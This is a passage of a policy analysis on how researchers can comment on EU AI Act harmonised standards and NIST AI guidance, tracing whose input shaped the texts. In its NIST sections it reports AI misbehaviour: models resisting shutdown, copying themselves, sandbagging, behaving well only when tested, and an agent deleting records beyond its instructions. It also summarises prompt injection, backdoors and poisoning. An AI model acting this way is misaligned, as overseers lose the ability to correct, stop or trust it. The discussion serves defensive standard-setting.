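By February 2026, when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman, seven Commission officials had registered with JTC 21 as "European Counsellors". Five of them work in the AI Office unit that supervises the AI Act. The counsellors attend plenaries, working groups and task groups, where they explain the law and review drafts but have no vote.

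Officials do influence the text by reviewing drafts. In February 2025, about a dozen officials, some of them from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed all the draft harmonised standards. They found problems with the level of detail of the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The European Commission used a checklist it had agreed with CEN and CENELEC, under which a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible and appropriate for showing compliance with the law.

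That criterion would help the researcher who wants to replace the fixed list of distortions in a robustness test, because developers can train for a fixed list, which makes the test a poor way to show compliance. But if each tester picks unseen distortions freely, two laboratories may get different results, and an official could object under the same criterion that the test isn't reproducible. She could reduce that risk by specifying how testers should draw the distortions, for example at random from a defined family, without showing the developer the draw before the test.

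The Commission now reviews draft standards earlier. At the Copenhagen plenary in November 2025, officials said they would assess every requested standard before its public enquiry, according to ETUC. They had already reviewed the cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), and listed improvements it needed before it could give a presumption of conformity. The drafting team responded with a comprehensive rewrite. This is better evidence of influence than most participants can offer, but the Commission has leverage that ordinary commenters lack, because it can refuse to cite the standard. Their best chance may be to convince the officials before they review a draft.

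### The decisions of autumn 2025

The Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC oversee the standards programme. On 30 September 2025 they paused the registration of any new JTC 21 proposal not directly linked to the Commission's AI request, though they accepted that some of these proposals met a market need. At a meeting on 14–16 October, they asked JTC 21 to have small drafting groups of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a draft that passes its enquiry vote to be published without the formal vote that normally follows.

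Under the hold, JTC 21 cannot register a new project unless the proposer ties it to one of the ten areas in the request, such as human oversight. This would apply, for example, if a national body proposed a European standard on a researcher's protocol for testing whether an AI agent hides its actions from its overseers. The researcher could still offer parts of the protocol to an existing draft or propose the standard in SC 42, and JTC 21 might later adopt it from there.

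Because the small drafting groups are made up of already active experts, newcomers can no longer take part in the stage at which a missing sentence is easiest to add. The working group receives each finished draft for information and final comments, so a newcomer with a seat there can still object, but only after others have written the text. CEN and CENELEC stress that the enquiry stays open to everyone.

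Skipping the formal vote matters mostly because it postpones the handling of comments. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, if a draft passes its enquiry and skips the vote, JTC 21 will deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard, which it is to start immediately after publication. A researcher could therefore find a serious flaw in a test, submit a sound comment on time, and still see the flawed test published and perhaps cited in the Official Journal.

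Under the ordinary procedure, the group deals with comments before the draft moves forward. One example is a draft on the competences of professional AI ethicists, which is not among the standards the Commission requested. It was approved in an enquiry that closed in December 2025. The editor published proposed answers to the comments in January, and the group set aside a meeting in February to discuss the answers that participants disputed.

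CEN and CENELEC justified the package by citing urgent demand for standards, which they wanted available by the last quarter of 2026. They said they had consulted the Annex III organisations and called the measures exceptional and temporary. The Commission supported the measures and blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. JTC 21's secretariat instead attributed the delays to the complexity of the subject, the time consensus takes, and the large number of experts new to drafting standards. Its explanation appears in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides for national governments.

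If inexperienced drafters slowed the work, it makes sense for the small drafting groups to rely on people who know the procedure. But if the committee lacks people who understand AI testing, these groups may keep out the people it needs. Both problems could exist at once, since many people who know how to test a model have never written a standard.

Some working group experts objected to the Boards' decisions. ETUC doesn't say what their concerns were, but it reports that the chair of JTC 21 wrote an implementation plan with the convenors and project leaders to take those concerns into account. An obvious worry is that a working group could lose control of a text it sees only at the end. The case for haste has weakened, because the EU has since postponed the main high-risk duties.

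The hold probably still applied in early December 2026. According to ETUC, it lasts until the requested standards have gone through enquiry and the responsible working group has resolved the comments. This could mean that each working group is released separately once its own drafts have completed both steps. That would have made little difference in July 2026, when Portail Qualité still listed unfinished drafts from all four groups that write the requested standards. The drafts covered subjects including risk management, bias, human oversight and cybersecurity.

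### EN 18286, from proposal to legal effect

The standard on quality management was the first to complete the whole procedure. EN 18286 tells providers of high-risk AI systems how to organise their responsibilities, documentation and checks, in support of Article 17 of the AI Act. Its history shows when outsiders could comment:

| Date | Step | Way in for an outside comment |
|---|---|---|
| By September 2024 | JTC 21 adopts the proposal | National committee |
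| Until 14 October 2025 | Working Group 2 writes the draft and agrees on it | Member of the working group |
| October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | Public enquiry | Anyone, through a national body |
| February to 6 March 2026 | Editor proposes answers; group meets on disputed ones | Member of the working group |
| Spring 2026 | Commission review, then formal vote | Letter to the Commission; national committee |
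| 12 July 2026 | Adoption | None |
| 14 October 2026 | Legal effect through the Official Journal | Member state or European Parliament, by formal objection |

ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) recorded that JTC 21 adopted two proposals in 2024, one for this project and one for a conformity assessment framework. Around the same time, the committee declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC because of the specific European context. Researchers who wanted to influence those standards therefore had to go to JTC 21 rather than rely on SC 42.

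Working Group 2 unanimously agreed on the draft on 14 October 2025, but the national bodies then rejected it. Approval depends on the number of members in favour and on a count weighted by population, and the draft failed on both, ETUC reported. The enquiry brought in 1,288 comments. The project editor drafted an answer to each, and participants who disagreed could ask the group to reconsider. The group set aside 2 to 6 March 2026 to go through these requests in London.

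The comments probably had more effect because the draft failed. JTC 21 had to deal with all 1,288 before trying again, whereas it could have published a successful draft at once and left them for the next version. As in SC 42, a researcher with a serious objection should therefore ask her national committee both to forward her comment and to vote no.

According to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, a standard was out for formal vote that spring after the Commission's review. Judging by the dates, this was EN 18286. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July, and that it gained legal effect on 14 October through a Commission decision in the Official Journal. The October date was exactly a year after the working group agreed on the draft.

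Germany's public comment period opened after the European enquiry closed in January. DIN published a bilingual edition of the draft on 20 February 2026 and accepted comments until 20 April. The London meeting was over by the second week of March, so comments sent to DIN in April came too late for the discussion of the enquiry comments, though they may have informed Germany's formal vote. A researcher should therefore check the European closing date as well as the national one.

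There is little public trace of who changed EN 18286. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC says its experts contributed from the beginning and argued for clear requirements on consumer protection. This is the weakest level of trace, and ANEC doesn't identify a specific clause. Anyone can buy the enquiry draft and the final standard and compare them, but the comments on the draft are not public.

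Even after citation, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object that a standard does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission can then keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it. A researcher who shows that systems can meet the standard and still violate the Act could take that evidence to a national ministry.

### Where the other drafts stand

Most of the drafts had moved on by late 2026, and the trustworthiness standard had split into several parts. These are the latest public stages:

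| Draft | Subject | Latest public stage |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry from 7 May 2026; publication planned for 30 March 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry from 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Under development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Enquiry; German comments closed on 7 October 2026 |
| No current number known | Accuracy and robustness | Draft due to go to the Commission, February 2026 |
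| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Under development, July 2026 |

A researcher in December 2026 would probably find none of these drafts open to general comment, because no enquiry on them had a known closing date after 7 October. The cybersecurity and transparency drafts are the most likely to open next. Working groups may still be resolving comments on the others, and a national expert could raise a point in those groups. After JTC 21's plenary in Winterthur on 6–9 October, CEN-CENELEC (2026) described the harmonised standards as on the "final stretch".

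The risk management draft is the easiest to study from outside because iTeh Standards, which sells standards, shows a long sample for free. The sample, *AI Risk Management*, covers hazard identification, foreseeable misuse, testing before release and monitoring afterwards. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify an acceptable level. Researchers could therefore propose better methods for finding hazards or planning tests, but a proposal for a numerical limit on risk would face the objection that it is out of scope.

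The sample also contains a mistake that a reader could have reported. The draft of May 2026 refers to prEN 18229-1 as the standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, but by then the committee was splitting those subjects into separate parts. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (2026) dates the separate project on human oversight to 11 March, and CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists Part 1, covering only logging, as going to enquiry on 28 May. A provider who followed the draft's reference to find the rules on oversight would look in the wrong document.

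Accuracy and robustness used to be Part 2 of the same standard, but Part 2 now covers transparency. In January 2026 the working group was still settling comments on the accuracy and robustness text. Experts had to work quickly, because requests for reconsideration closed on 27 January and the group met to deal with them on 28 and 30 January, according to ETUC. In July, Portail Qualité listed no European draft on accuracy and robustness, although its list covers only major projects. A researcher with a finding about robustness tests should ask the national body what has happened to the text before writing a comment. SC 42 is also working on a standard on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, and JTC 21's engineering group follows that project.

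The drafts on bias and datasets are at an earlier stage. JTC 21 circulated a working draft on bias in March 2026 for a five-week consultation, and ETUC proposed more guidance on reducing bias. An enquiry on either draft would give researchers in those fields another chance to comment.

Working Group 2 also planned to start a catalogue of AI risks in 2026, using contributions it had set aside so that it could finish the risk management standard sooner. This is probably the same project as the AI risk management checklist that Portail Qualité listed in July, still without a number. It is planned as a technical report, so it will not itself give a presumption of conformity. But providers who must identify hazards under the main standard may well start from such a list, and a researcher who has documented a new kind of failure could propose it as an entry.

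## What the comment record at NIST shows: requests for information and public drafts

NIST's comment record is more open than those of SC 42 and JTC 21. Anyone can read the responses to its 2026 request for information on AI agents and compare them with what the agency wrote next. The comparison often shows that NIST took up an idea, but it much less often shows whose comment persuaded the agency.

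### How a request for information works

NIST publishes a request for information in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and opens a docket, a numbered public file, on regulations.gov. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) came out on 8 January under docket NIST-2025-0035, with responses due by 9 March. NIST particularly wanted to hear from people who develop or deploy agents and from computer security researchers, but anyone could respond.

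NIST accepted responses only through the website, not by post, fax or email. It promised to post every relevant comment that arrived on time "without change or redaction", so a researcher who has found an unpatched vulnerability should leave out the details. NIST also asked for copies of studies that are not widely published, so a researcher can put a new result on the public record with a date, which helps if the same idea later appears in guidance.

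NIST said it would consider all relevant comments, but it did not promise to answer them. US agencies have to respond to significant comments when they make binding rules, but NIST's guidance is voluntary, so it can reject a suggestion without explaining why. In SC 42, by contrast, a commenter's national body receives an observation on each comment made at the enquiry stage.

### How a public draft works

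With a public draft, NIST asks for comments on a text it has already written. A bulletin about a draft security handbook, SP 800-100 (NIST, 2026), shows the usual arrangements: a comment period (12 October to 4 December), a template and an email address. NIST sent the bulletin nine days after the period opened, so anyone who relied on it had 44 days instead of 53. When comments are sent by email, there may be no docket, and outsiders see them only if NIST chooses to post them.

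Some documents go through more than one public draft. On 2 December 2026, NIST released a second draft of a cybersecurity profile for semiconductor manufacturing, with three months for comment. NIST sometimes requests comments on finished documents too. In May 2026 it did so for SP 800-52, its guidelines for securing internet connections, and in November it announced that it would revise them after reviewing the responses. The board responsible for that review handles cryptography, so AI guidance may not be reviewed in the same way.

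A response to a request for information has no clause to correct, so it should state which numbered question it answers, as NIST asked respondents to do in January. A comment on a draft should identify the clause, state the objection and supply replacement text. It also needs evidence in enough detail for a drafter to judge it, such as how many systems the researcher tested and what instructions those systems received. The replacement text should suit the document. NIST's AI guidance is voluntary, so a recommended practice is easier to insert than a legal duty.

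### What NIST asked about AI agents

According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the January request was part of the Trump administration's push to move NIST's AI work from evaluating existential risk to security practices and measurement.

NIST asked about three kinds of risk. The first was attacks through hostile data, such as indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. The second was models with a planted backdoor. The third was models that nobody has tampered with but that threaten security anyway, for example because they "pursue misaligned objectives". A researcher who studies deception could therefore still respond, provided she presented her findings as a security problem.

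NIST limited its request to information on agents whose actions have lasting effects outside the agent system itself. It did not want general material on chatbots or feedback on people using agents to carry out cyberattacks.

| Topic | What NIST asked | Priority questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threats | How agents' risks differ from those of other software, vary between systems, slow adoption and change over time; what is special about groups of agents | 1(a), 1(d) |
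| 2. Practices | Which controls improve security and how mature they are; whether they will hold as models improve; how to patch agents; which existing guidance fits | 2(a), 2(e) |
| 3. Assessment | How to find threats during development and detect incidents later; how to assess a particular system; what model developers and user manuals should disclose | 3(a), 3(b) |
| 4. Deployment | How to restrict an agent's access, undo its actions, manage its dealings with people and other systems, and monitor it; how common agents are on the open internet | 4(a), 4(b), 4(d) |
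| 5. Other | What would speed up good practice; where government should help; which research to prioritise; what other countries and fields do | None |

NIST marked nine of the 24 questions as priorities for respondents with little time. The nine did not include the question about research priorities or the one about threats specific to groups of agents.

### Who answered

More than 930 organisations and individuals responded, according to the docket figure in Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted only "over 80 substantive comments", probably because the docket figure includes all responses. Their list leaves out a detailed submission by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, so the number of substantive responses is probably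 higher.

Companies and trade associations dominate the list, which includes AI developers such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with security firms, banks and consultancies. Only five university groups appear, from Princeton, MIT, Wharton, Johns Hopkins and Georgetown. The MIT group filed its paper on the 2025 AI Agent Index with its comment. Japan's national body for SC 42, a voting member of that international committee, also responded through the same route that is open to any individual.

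The most common request was that NIST extend its existing frameworks to agents instead of writing a separate one. Amazon, Microsoft and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) all wanted this. Respondents broadly agreed that indirect prompt injection was the main threat and that developers could not rely on the model to refuse hostile instructions. CSET and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supported this with research in which attacks tailored to a defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

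Trade groups mostly asked for voluntary, flexible guidance. TechNet, which represents technology companies, warned in its response that rigid or premature mandates could lock in security methods before anyone knew which worked best, Cybersecurity Dive reported. TechNet and two banking groups also wanted NIST to build the new material into existing publications such as the AI Risk Management Framework.

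Several companies asked NIST to treat agents as digital identities with their own credentials, and Wallsten and Oh Lam point out that some were promoting their own designs. If NIST chose one, other firms would have to build around it. Wallsten and Oh Lam also expect published NIST guidance to influence negligence cases, government purchasing and insurance, even though compliance is voluntary. If they are right, a researcher who gets a test corrected could affect companies that never decided to follow NIST.

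### What safety researchers submitted

FLI's submission, *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026), covered loss of control most extensively. Mallah organised it by NIST's topic numbers and answered the priority questions first. He argued that tests had already shown frontier models resisting shutdown, copying themselves and deliberately underperforming when evaluated, so security guidance should treat such behaviour as a baseline.

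His most useful idea for a security agency was probably the "synthetic insider threat". An agent with legitimate access could gradually collect data and credentials through permitted steps, without setting off an alarm. If it could also tell when it was being tested, it might behave well during a red-team exercise and resume afterwards. Mallah therefore wanted evaluators to observe agents covertly for long periods under realistic conditions. The comparison makes a finding about deceptive models easier for security staff to recognise, because they already know how to think about employees who abuse their access.

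He recommended that permissions expire unless someone renews them, and that an agent need fresh human approval to create more agents than its limit allows. He also recommended that logs record the agent's plans and tool calls as well as its final output. He said fixed controls outside the model should come before any AI monitor, because an agent that can deceive people may also deceive another model. In support, he cited research in which FLI's president and his group at MIT found that AI monitoring fails predictably when the monitored model is more capable than the monitor.

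Mallah also answered NIST's question about maturity. He judged that permission limits and audit logs are well understood but underused, and that methods to detect coordination between agents are unvalidated and at an early research stage. This distinction helps a drafter decide what to recommend now and what to leave for later.

Other parts of the submission would be harder for a drafter to use. Mallah reported that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in 79 of 100 tests by Palisade Research, but he did not describe the test conditions. How worrying that figure is depends partly on what the researchers had told the model about being shut down, and a drafter would have to read the study to find out.

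Researchers elsewhere focused on measurement. In *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, asked NIST to develop rigorous ways to evaluate agents and to consider funding research on resistance to prompt injection. The Princeton group argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9 to 99.999 per cent, well above what current agents achieve, and called for protocols to measure it. Anthropic drew on its own security research, including work on prompt injection and attacks that plant false information in an agent's memory.

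Academic computer scientists also responded through the Computing Community Consortium. Mackoul (2026) wrote in *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the consortium's blog, that securing agents is in many ways fundamentally different from earlier cybersecurity problems, a view most companies on the docket would have shared.

### What NIST's summary took from the responses

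NIST published its summary of the responses, AI 800-5, in May 2026. Peter Cihon, one of its five authors, was also the contact person in the January notice, so he was the obvious person for researchers to write to with follow-up questions.

Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found that commenters widely agreed that agents present new security threats and that these threats discourage adoption. They also largely agreed that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. Commenters wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, promote standards and help organisations share information.

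These findings closely follow NIST's questions. The agency had asked whether security threats were slowing adoption and where existing practices might not suit agents. By choosing the questions, it largely determined where it could later report agreement.

The abstract refers to "commenters" as a group, which is a third-level trace (a statement by the body that it used the input) for the docket as a whole. The finding that existing frameworks are applicable but have gaps can't be credited to Mallah, for example, because nearly everyone else thought the same. AI 800-5 is also a report on opinions, so an idea in it still has to get into guidance before any developer has a reason to follow it.

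### The guidance of October 2026

Five months later, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) published guidance on a closely related subject. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

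In their introduction, the three agencies name the NIST Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-61, NIST's guide to incident response, as foundations. They do not mention the January request there. Any link to the responses therefore has to come from the wording, and two passages are close enough to compare:

| | What counts as an incident | Stopping an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Anthropic and Microsoft: existing definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm | FLI: monitors need "shutdown-triggering authority, not merely alerting authority" |
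| Earlier wording | Federal information security law: harm to information or systems "without lawful authority" | January request: "undoes, rollbacks, or negations for unwanted actions" |
| October wording | "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" | "Mitigate and Shut Down Undesired Activity" |
| Trace | Second level, moderate | Second level, weak |

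The two companies' complaint about the definition would apply if an operator gave an agent access to a database to correct errors, and the agent deleted the records to finish sooner. The legal definition depends partly on whether someone acted without authority, and this agent had permission to use the database. The October definition depends on whether anyone told the agent to do what it did and whether the action broke the operator's rules, even unwritten ones.

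The match is fairly distinctive because the new definition solves the particular problem that Anthropic and Microsoft raised, but it doesn't prove that they caused the change. Anyone drafting guidance on agents that exceed their instructions would soon run into the same problem, and staff at the NSA or CISA could have written the definition without reading the docket.

The match with FLI's request is much looser. Mallah wanted monitors to be able to stop an agent without waiting for human approval, whereas the October heading only recommends that organisations be able to shut down unwanted activity. Stopping damage is also a normal part of incident response, so the agencies would probably have included it anyway.

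The agencies' choice of subject is more striking than either passage. Respondents worried mainly about prompt injection, but the agencies define "uninstructed" to exclude actions that an attacker directed. Their definition of a control incident therefore covers the risk that safety researchers emphasised, in which a model that nobody has compromised goes beyond what its operator wanted. This focus may have come from NIST's own staff rather than from the comments, since the January request already included misaligned objectives.

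NIST also kept some of its January wording through the whole process. The notice described agent systems as a generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives it tools "to take a range of discretionary actions", possibly with several sub-agents. The October definition repeats this almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The drafters changed the opening, which no longer requires that an agent's actions affect "real-world systems or environments". That suits guidance on training and testing, where an agent may act only in a simulated environment. A researcher who disagrees with a definition in a request for information should say so in her response, because NIST may reuse the definition.

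FLI's request for an AI bill of materials was less successful. Mallah wanted a "standardized, mandatory disclosure" of the models, software, tools and outside services in each agent system, with their known vulnerabilities. None of the ten October practices is such an inventory, and all are voluntary. NIST could not have made disclosure mandatory because it does not regulate AI companies. It could still recommend an inventory in later guidance on agents in use, and a researcher who wants that would do better to propose what the inventory should contain than to ask for a legal duty to disclose it.

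### Four documents and their drafts

NIST released two public drafts of its AI Risk Management Framework in 2022 and completed it in January 2023. Anthony Barrett and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, urged NIST to include catastrophic risks in risk assessment. Under the final text, if "catastrophic risks are present", an organisation should safely stop developing or deploying the system until it can manage them. This fits what Barrett's group wanted, but it is a second-level trace at best, because others probably raised the subject too and the phrase is too common to attribute to one commenter.

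The April 2024 draft of AI 600-1, the framework's profile for generative AI, listed "CBRN Information" as a risk, referring to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the final version of July 2024, the heading became "CBRN Information or Capabilities". The old heading could have led evaluators to test only whether a model repeats existing dangerous information, but a model that helps someone design a new toxin may give them a capability without doing so. Researchers were widely discussing AI design tools for biology at the time, so the new heading alone does not show that any one of them prompted the change.

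AI 800-1, on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models, was less successful. NIST released the first draft on 26 July 2024 and a second in January 2025, which added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. NIST explained in a note that the second draft relied on Executive Order 14110 for its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". President Trump revoked that order the same month. The January 2026 request still cited the second draft, so NIST had apparently not finished the document a year later. Comments that improved the second draft may therefore have changed a text that never became final.

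The draft of AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks for language models, came out on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments by 31 March, because consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), it recommends that evaluators state what they want to measure and whether the benchmark measures it directly or by proxy, and that they guard against cheating, such as models looking up answers online.

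That advice on cheating was already in the January draft of AI 800-2 when Mallah told NIST, in March 2026, that benchmark evaluations should include explicit controls for it. He also linked to a blog post on the subject by NIST's own AI centre, so NIST probably influenced him rather than the other way round. Someone who compared his comment only with the final version could easily misread the match as evidence that NIST had taken his advice.

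The documents have reached different stages:

| Document | What NIST put out for comment | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | Drafts, March and August 2022 | Final, January 2023 |
| AI 600-1, generative AI | Draft, April 2024 | Final, July 2024 |
| AI 800-1, misuse risk | Drafts, July 2024 and January 2025 | Second draft, still cited in January 2026 |
| AI 800-2, benchmarks | Draft, January 2026 | Comments closed 31 March 2026 |
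| AI 800-5, responses on agents | Request for information, January 2026 | Published, May 2026 |
| SP 2400-801, uplift | Draft, November 2026 | Open until 22 February 2027 |

NIST has also had a new edition of its report on adversarial machine learning out for comment since 9 November.

### A live case: measuring uplift

As of early December 2026, the draft most relevant to researchers who run experiments with people is SP 2400-801, on evaluating how much AI raises human capability. NIST calls it an initial public draft, so there may be another before the final version. Outside evidence could help because these uplift studies involve many choices that can change the result.

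In the simplest design, researchers randomly give some participants access to a model and compare what share of each group completes a task. If p₁ is the success rate with the model and p₀ the rate without it, the uplift is p₁ − p₀. For example, if 16 of 40 people succeed with the model and 10 of 40 without it, the rates are 40 and 25 per cent, and the uplift is 15 percentage points.

With groups this small, the estimate is very uncertain. Its standard error is the square root of p₁(1 − p₁)/40 + p₀(1 − p₀)/40, or about 10 points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −5 to +35 points. The model may have no effect or a very large one. If the researchers tested 400 people in each group and found the same rates, the interval would narrow to between 9 and 21 points.

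The measured uplift depends just as much on the comparison group. The participants who scored 25 per cent without the model may have had a search engine. If people with no tools succeed 10 per cent of the time, comparing against them gives the same model an uplift of 30 points instead of 15. A developer could choose the baseline that makes its model look safer, unless the guidance specifies which one to use or requires evaluators to report both.

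A researcher who finds that the draft does not deal adequately with small samples could send NIST a comment like this:

| Part of the comment | Example |
|---|---|
| Section | The paragraph on reporting results |
| Problem | A developer could run a small study, find no clear difference and report that the model gives no uplift |
| Evidence | With 40 people per group and success rates of 40 and 25 per cent, the interval runs from −5 to +35 points |
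| Replacement wording | "Evaluators should report a confidence interval and should not treat one that includes zero as evidence of no uplift." |

She could add that the draft of AI 800-2 already recommends confidence intervals or standard errors for benchmark scores. NIST would then only have to apply its own advice to a second kind of study, which is easier than accepting a new principle. She should also save the November draft and publish her comment herself, so that others can check both against the final text.

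## Tracing research through citations and authorship in NIST reports

Reference lists and author lists are public, so anyone can check them without relying on a participant's account. NIST has published several versions of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which classifies the ways an adversary can make an AI system fail, misbehave or leak information. A reader can find the first version that cites a paper and compare that version's wording with the previous one's.

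### Five versions since 2019

Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019) wrote the first draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*. NIST took comments on it until January 2020 but never completed it. Oprea and Vassilev (2023) replaced it that March with a new draft numbered AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, and later versions have kept that title. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024) wrote the final version, published that January, and Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote the second edition, published that March.

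The latest version is a draft dated 9 November 2026, with a new number, SP 2400-102. NIST (2026) says it focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which have their own index. Comments are due by 18 December 2026, 39 days after the draft's date. NIST allowed almost seven months for comments on the draft by Oprea and Vassilev, and asked for the latest attacks, defences likely to last and new terms that needed standardising.

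Commenters can propose papers for the reference list. Vassilev and colleagues thank the people who commented on the 2023 draft and call their "suggested references" essential, but they don't identify the references or the commenters. The 2023 draft did list organisations whose staff had commented on an earlier version, including the NSA, the FBI, MIT and Google.

### From paper to published text

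In March 2023, Oprea and Vassilev mentioned prompt injection only briefly and cited a news item from The Register. Kai Greshake and colleagues had published a paper on indirect prompt injection only a few weeks earlier. In January 2024, Vassilev and colleagues based a whole section on that paper, citing it more than 30 times for the attacks and for all four defences they list.

The cited paper supplied most of the material that the section classifies. NIST mainly sorted the paper's findings by whether the attacker wants to disrupt a service, corrupt its output, extract private information or abuse the system for other ends. A weakness of NIST's account is that it relied heavily on one study of early products such as Bing Chat.

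The second edition gave the attack an identifier, NISTAML.015. Vassilev and colleagues now list it under the first three goals but not the fourth, which they renamed "misuse". The report's catalogue page notes an error on the first page of the index, so anyone who quotes an identifier should check for corrections.

Another paper from February 2023, by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, received one citation that added almost nothing and another that was substantial. It showed that data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from, was practical on very large datasets. Oprea and Vassilev had already warned, without a reference, that hackers could poison training data taken from the internet. In the final version, Vassilev and colleagues kept that sentence almost word for word, inserted "at scale" and cited the paper.

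The paper changed more than that sentence suggests, because the final version also cites it for a countermeasure that developers can act on. Dataset providers should publish a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for their data, and developers should check their downloads against it. Vassilev and colleagues warn that this may not work well for some of the largest datasets.

The wording can also change while the citation stays the same, which a comparison of the two reference lists would miss. Both versions cite a 2022 paper by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues on undetectable backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model. Oprea and Vassilev wrote that such attacks "can only" be countered by controlling who has access to the model and vetting outside components. In the later version, Vassilev and colleagues added "If proven practical" and changed "can"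 to "may".

Oprea and Vassilev gave safety research on catastrophic risk an unusually strong endorsement, writing that work by Anthony Barrett's Berkeley group "should be used for assessing and mitigating potentially catastrophic risks to society". The final version keeps the recommendation but cites the group's 2023 risk management profile for general-purpose AI instead of its 2022 paper. The recommendation is in the closing discussion, so a reader looking up a particular attack could easily miss it.

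The same sentence shows why tracing citations by number alone is risky. In the draft, the reference for the AI Risk Management Framework leads to Stanford's AI Index, an unrelated report. The final version corrects the mistake.

NIST reports also cite interpretability research, although NIST does not consider the field ready to standardise. Nora Belrose and colleagues developed the tuned lens, a tool that shows a model's provisional prediction at each layer. Vassilev and colleagues list it as a possible way to detect indirect prompt injection, since hostile inputs may produce unusual patterns in those predictions. They cite Greshake's paper for the same idea one sentence earlier, so they may have found the tuned lens through that paper.

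| Research | Published | First cited by NIST in AI 100-2 | Delay | Treatment in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, undetectable backdoors | April 2022 | Draft, March 2023 | 11 months | New class of attack, later with a caveat |
| Barrett and colleagues, catastrophic risk | June 2022 | Draft, March 2023 | 9 months | Recommended for use |
| Carlini and colleagues, large-scale poisoning | February 2023 | Final version, January 2024 | 11 months | Risk, with a countermeasure |
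| Greshake and colleagues, indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | Final version, January 2024 | 11 months | Basis of a section |
| Belrose and colleagues, tuned lens | March 2023 | Final version, January 2024 | 10 months | Possible defence |

The delays are similar mostly because of NIST's timetable. A paper from early 2020 would have waited about three years for the next draft, and one that just missed the January 2024 version had to wait 14 months. NIST cited all five of these papers, and we can't tell from a reference list how many relevant papers it passed over. It cited at least two of the five, on poisoning and the tuned lens, as preprints, so researchers can suggest their work before a journal or conference accepts it.

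### Who wrote the taxonomy with NIST

Outside authors outnumber NIST staff in every version except the March 2023 draft:

| Version | NIST staff | Outside authors |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, October 2019 | Tabassi | Burns, Hadjimichael, Molina-Markham and Sexton (MITRE) |
| Draft, March 2023 | Vassilev | Oprea (Northeastern University) |
| Final version, January 2024 | Vassilev | Oprea (Northeastern); Fordyce and Anderson (Robust Intelligence) |
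| Second edition, March 2025 | Vassilev; Hamin (US AI Safety Institute) | Oprea (Northeastern); Fordyce and Anderson (Cisco); Davies (UK AI Security Institute) |
| Draft, November 2026 | Vassilev; Hamin | Oprea (Northeastern); Fordyce (ElevenLabs); Davies (UK AI Security Institute) |

Author records can also mislead. The machine-readable data for the November draft produces the citation Hamin (2026), *Adversarial Machine Learning*, but the page itself lists five authors. A count based on that data would miss all three outside authors.

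In the 2023, 2024 and 2025 versions, the authors, including those from outside NIST, state that they contributed equally, so readers can't tell who wrote which part.

Co-authors probably bring their own research into a report. Alina Oprea co-wrote at least 11 of the roughly 260 references in the March 2023 draft. Two papers that Hyrum Anderson co-wrote were first cited in the version he joined. One is Carlini's poisoning paper, and the other is about the gap between academic attacks and real ones. This doesn't prove that he added them, since Carlini's paper was directly relevant and another author could easily have cited it. But a co-author is well placed to propose a paper and explain what the text should take from it.

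The front matter of the 2023, 2024 and 2025 versions doesn't explain how NIST chose the authors. All three mention conversations with experts, so personal contact may play a part. NIST also seems to value continuity, since Alie Fordyce has stayed on the author list while her affiliation changed from Robust Intelligence to Cisco and then to ElevenLabs. Vassilev and colleagues corrected the affiliations in the second edition to reflect corporate acquisitions. A researcher who wants to become a co-author could start by sending the team a detailed comment, but there is no published procedure.

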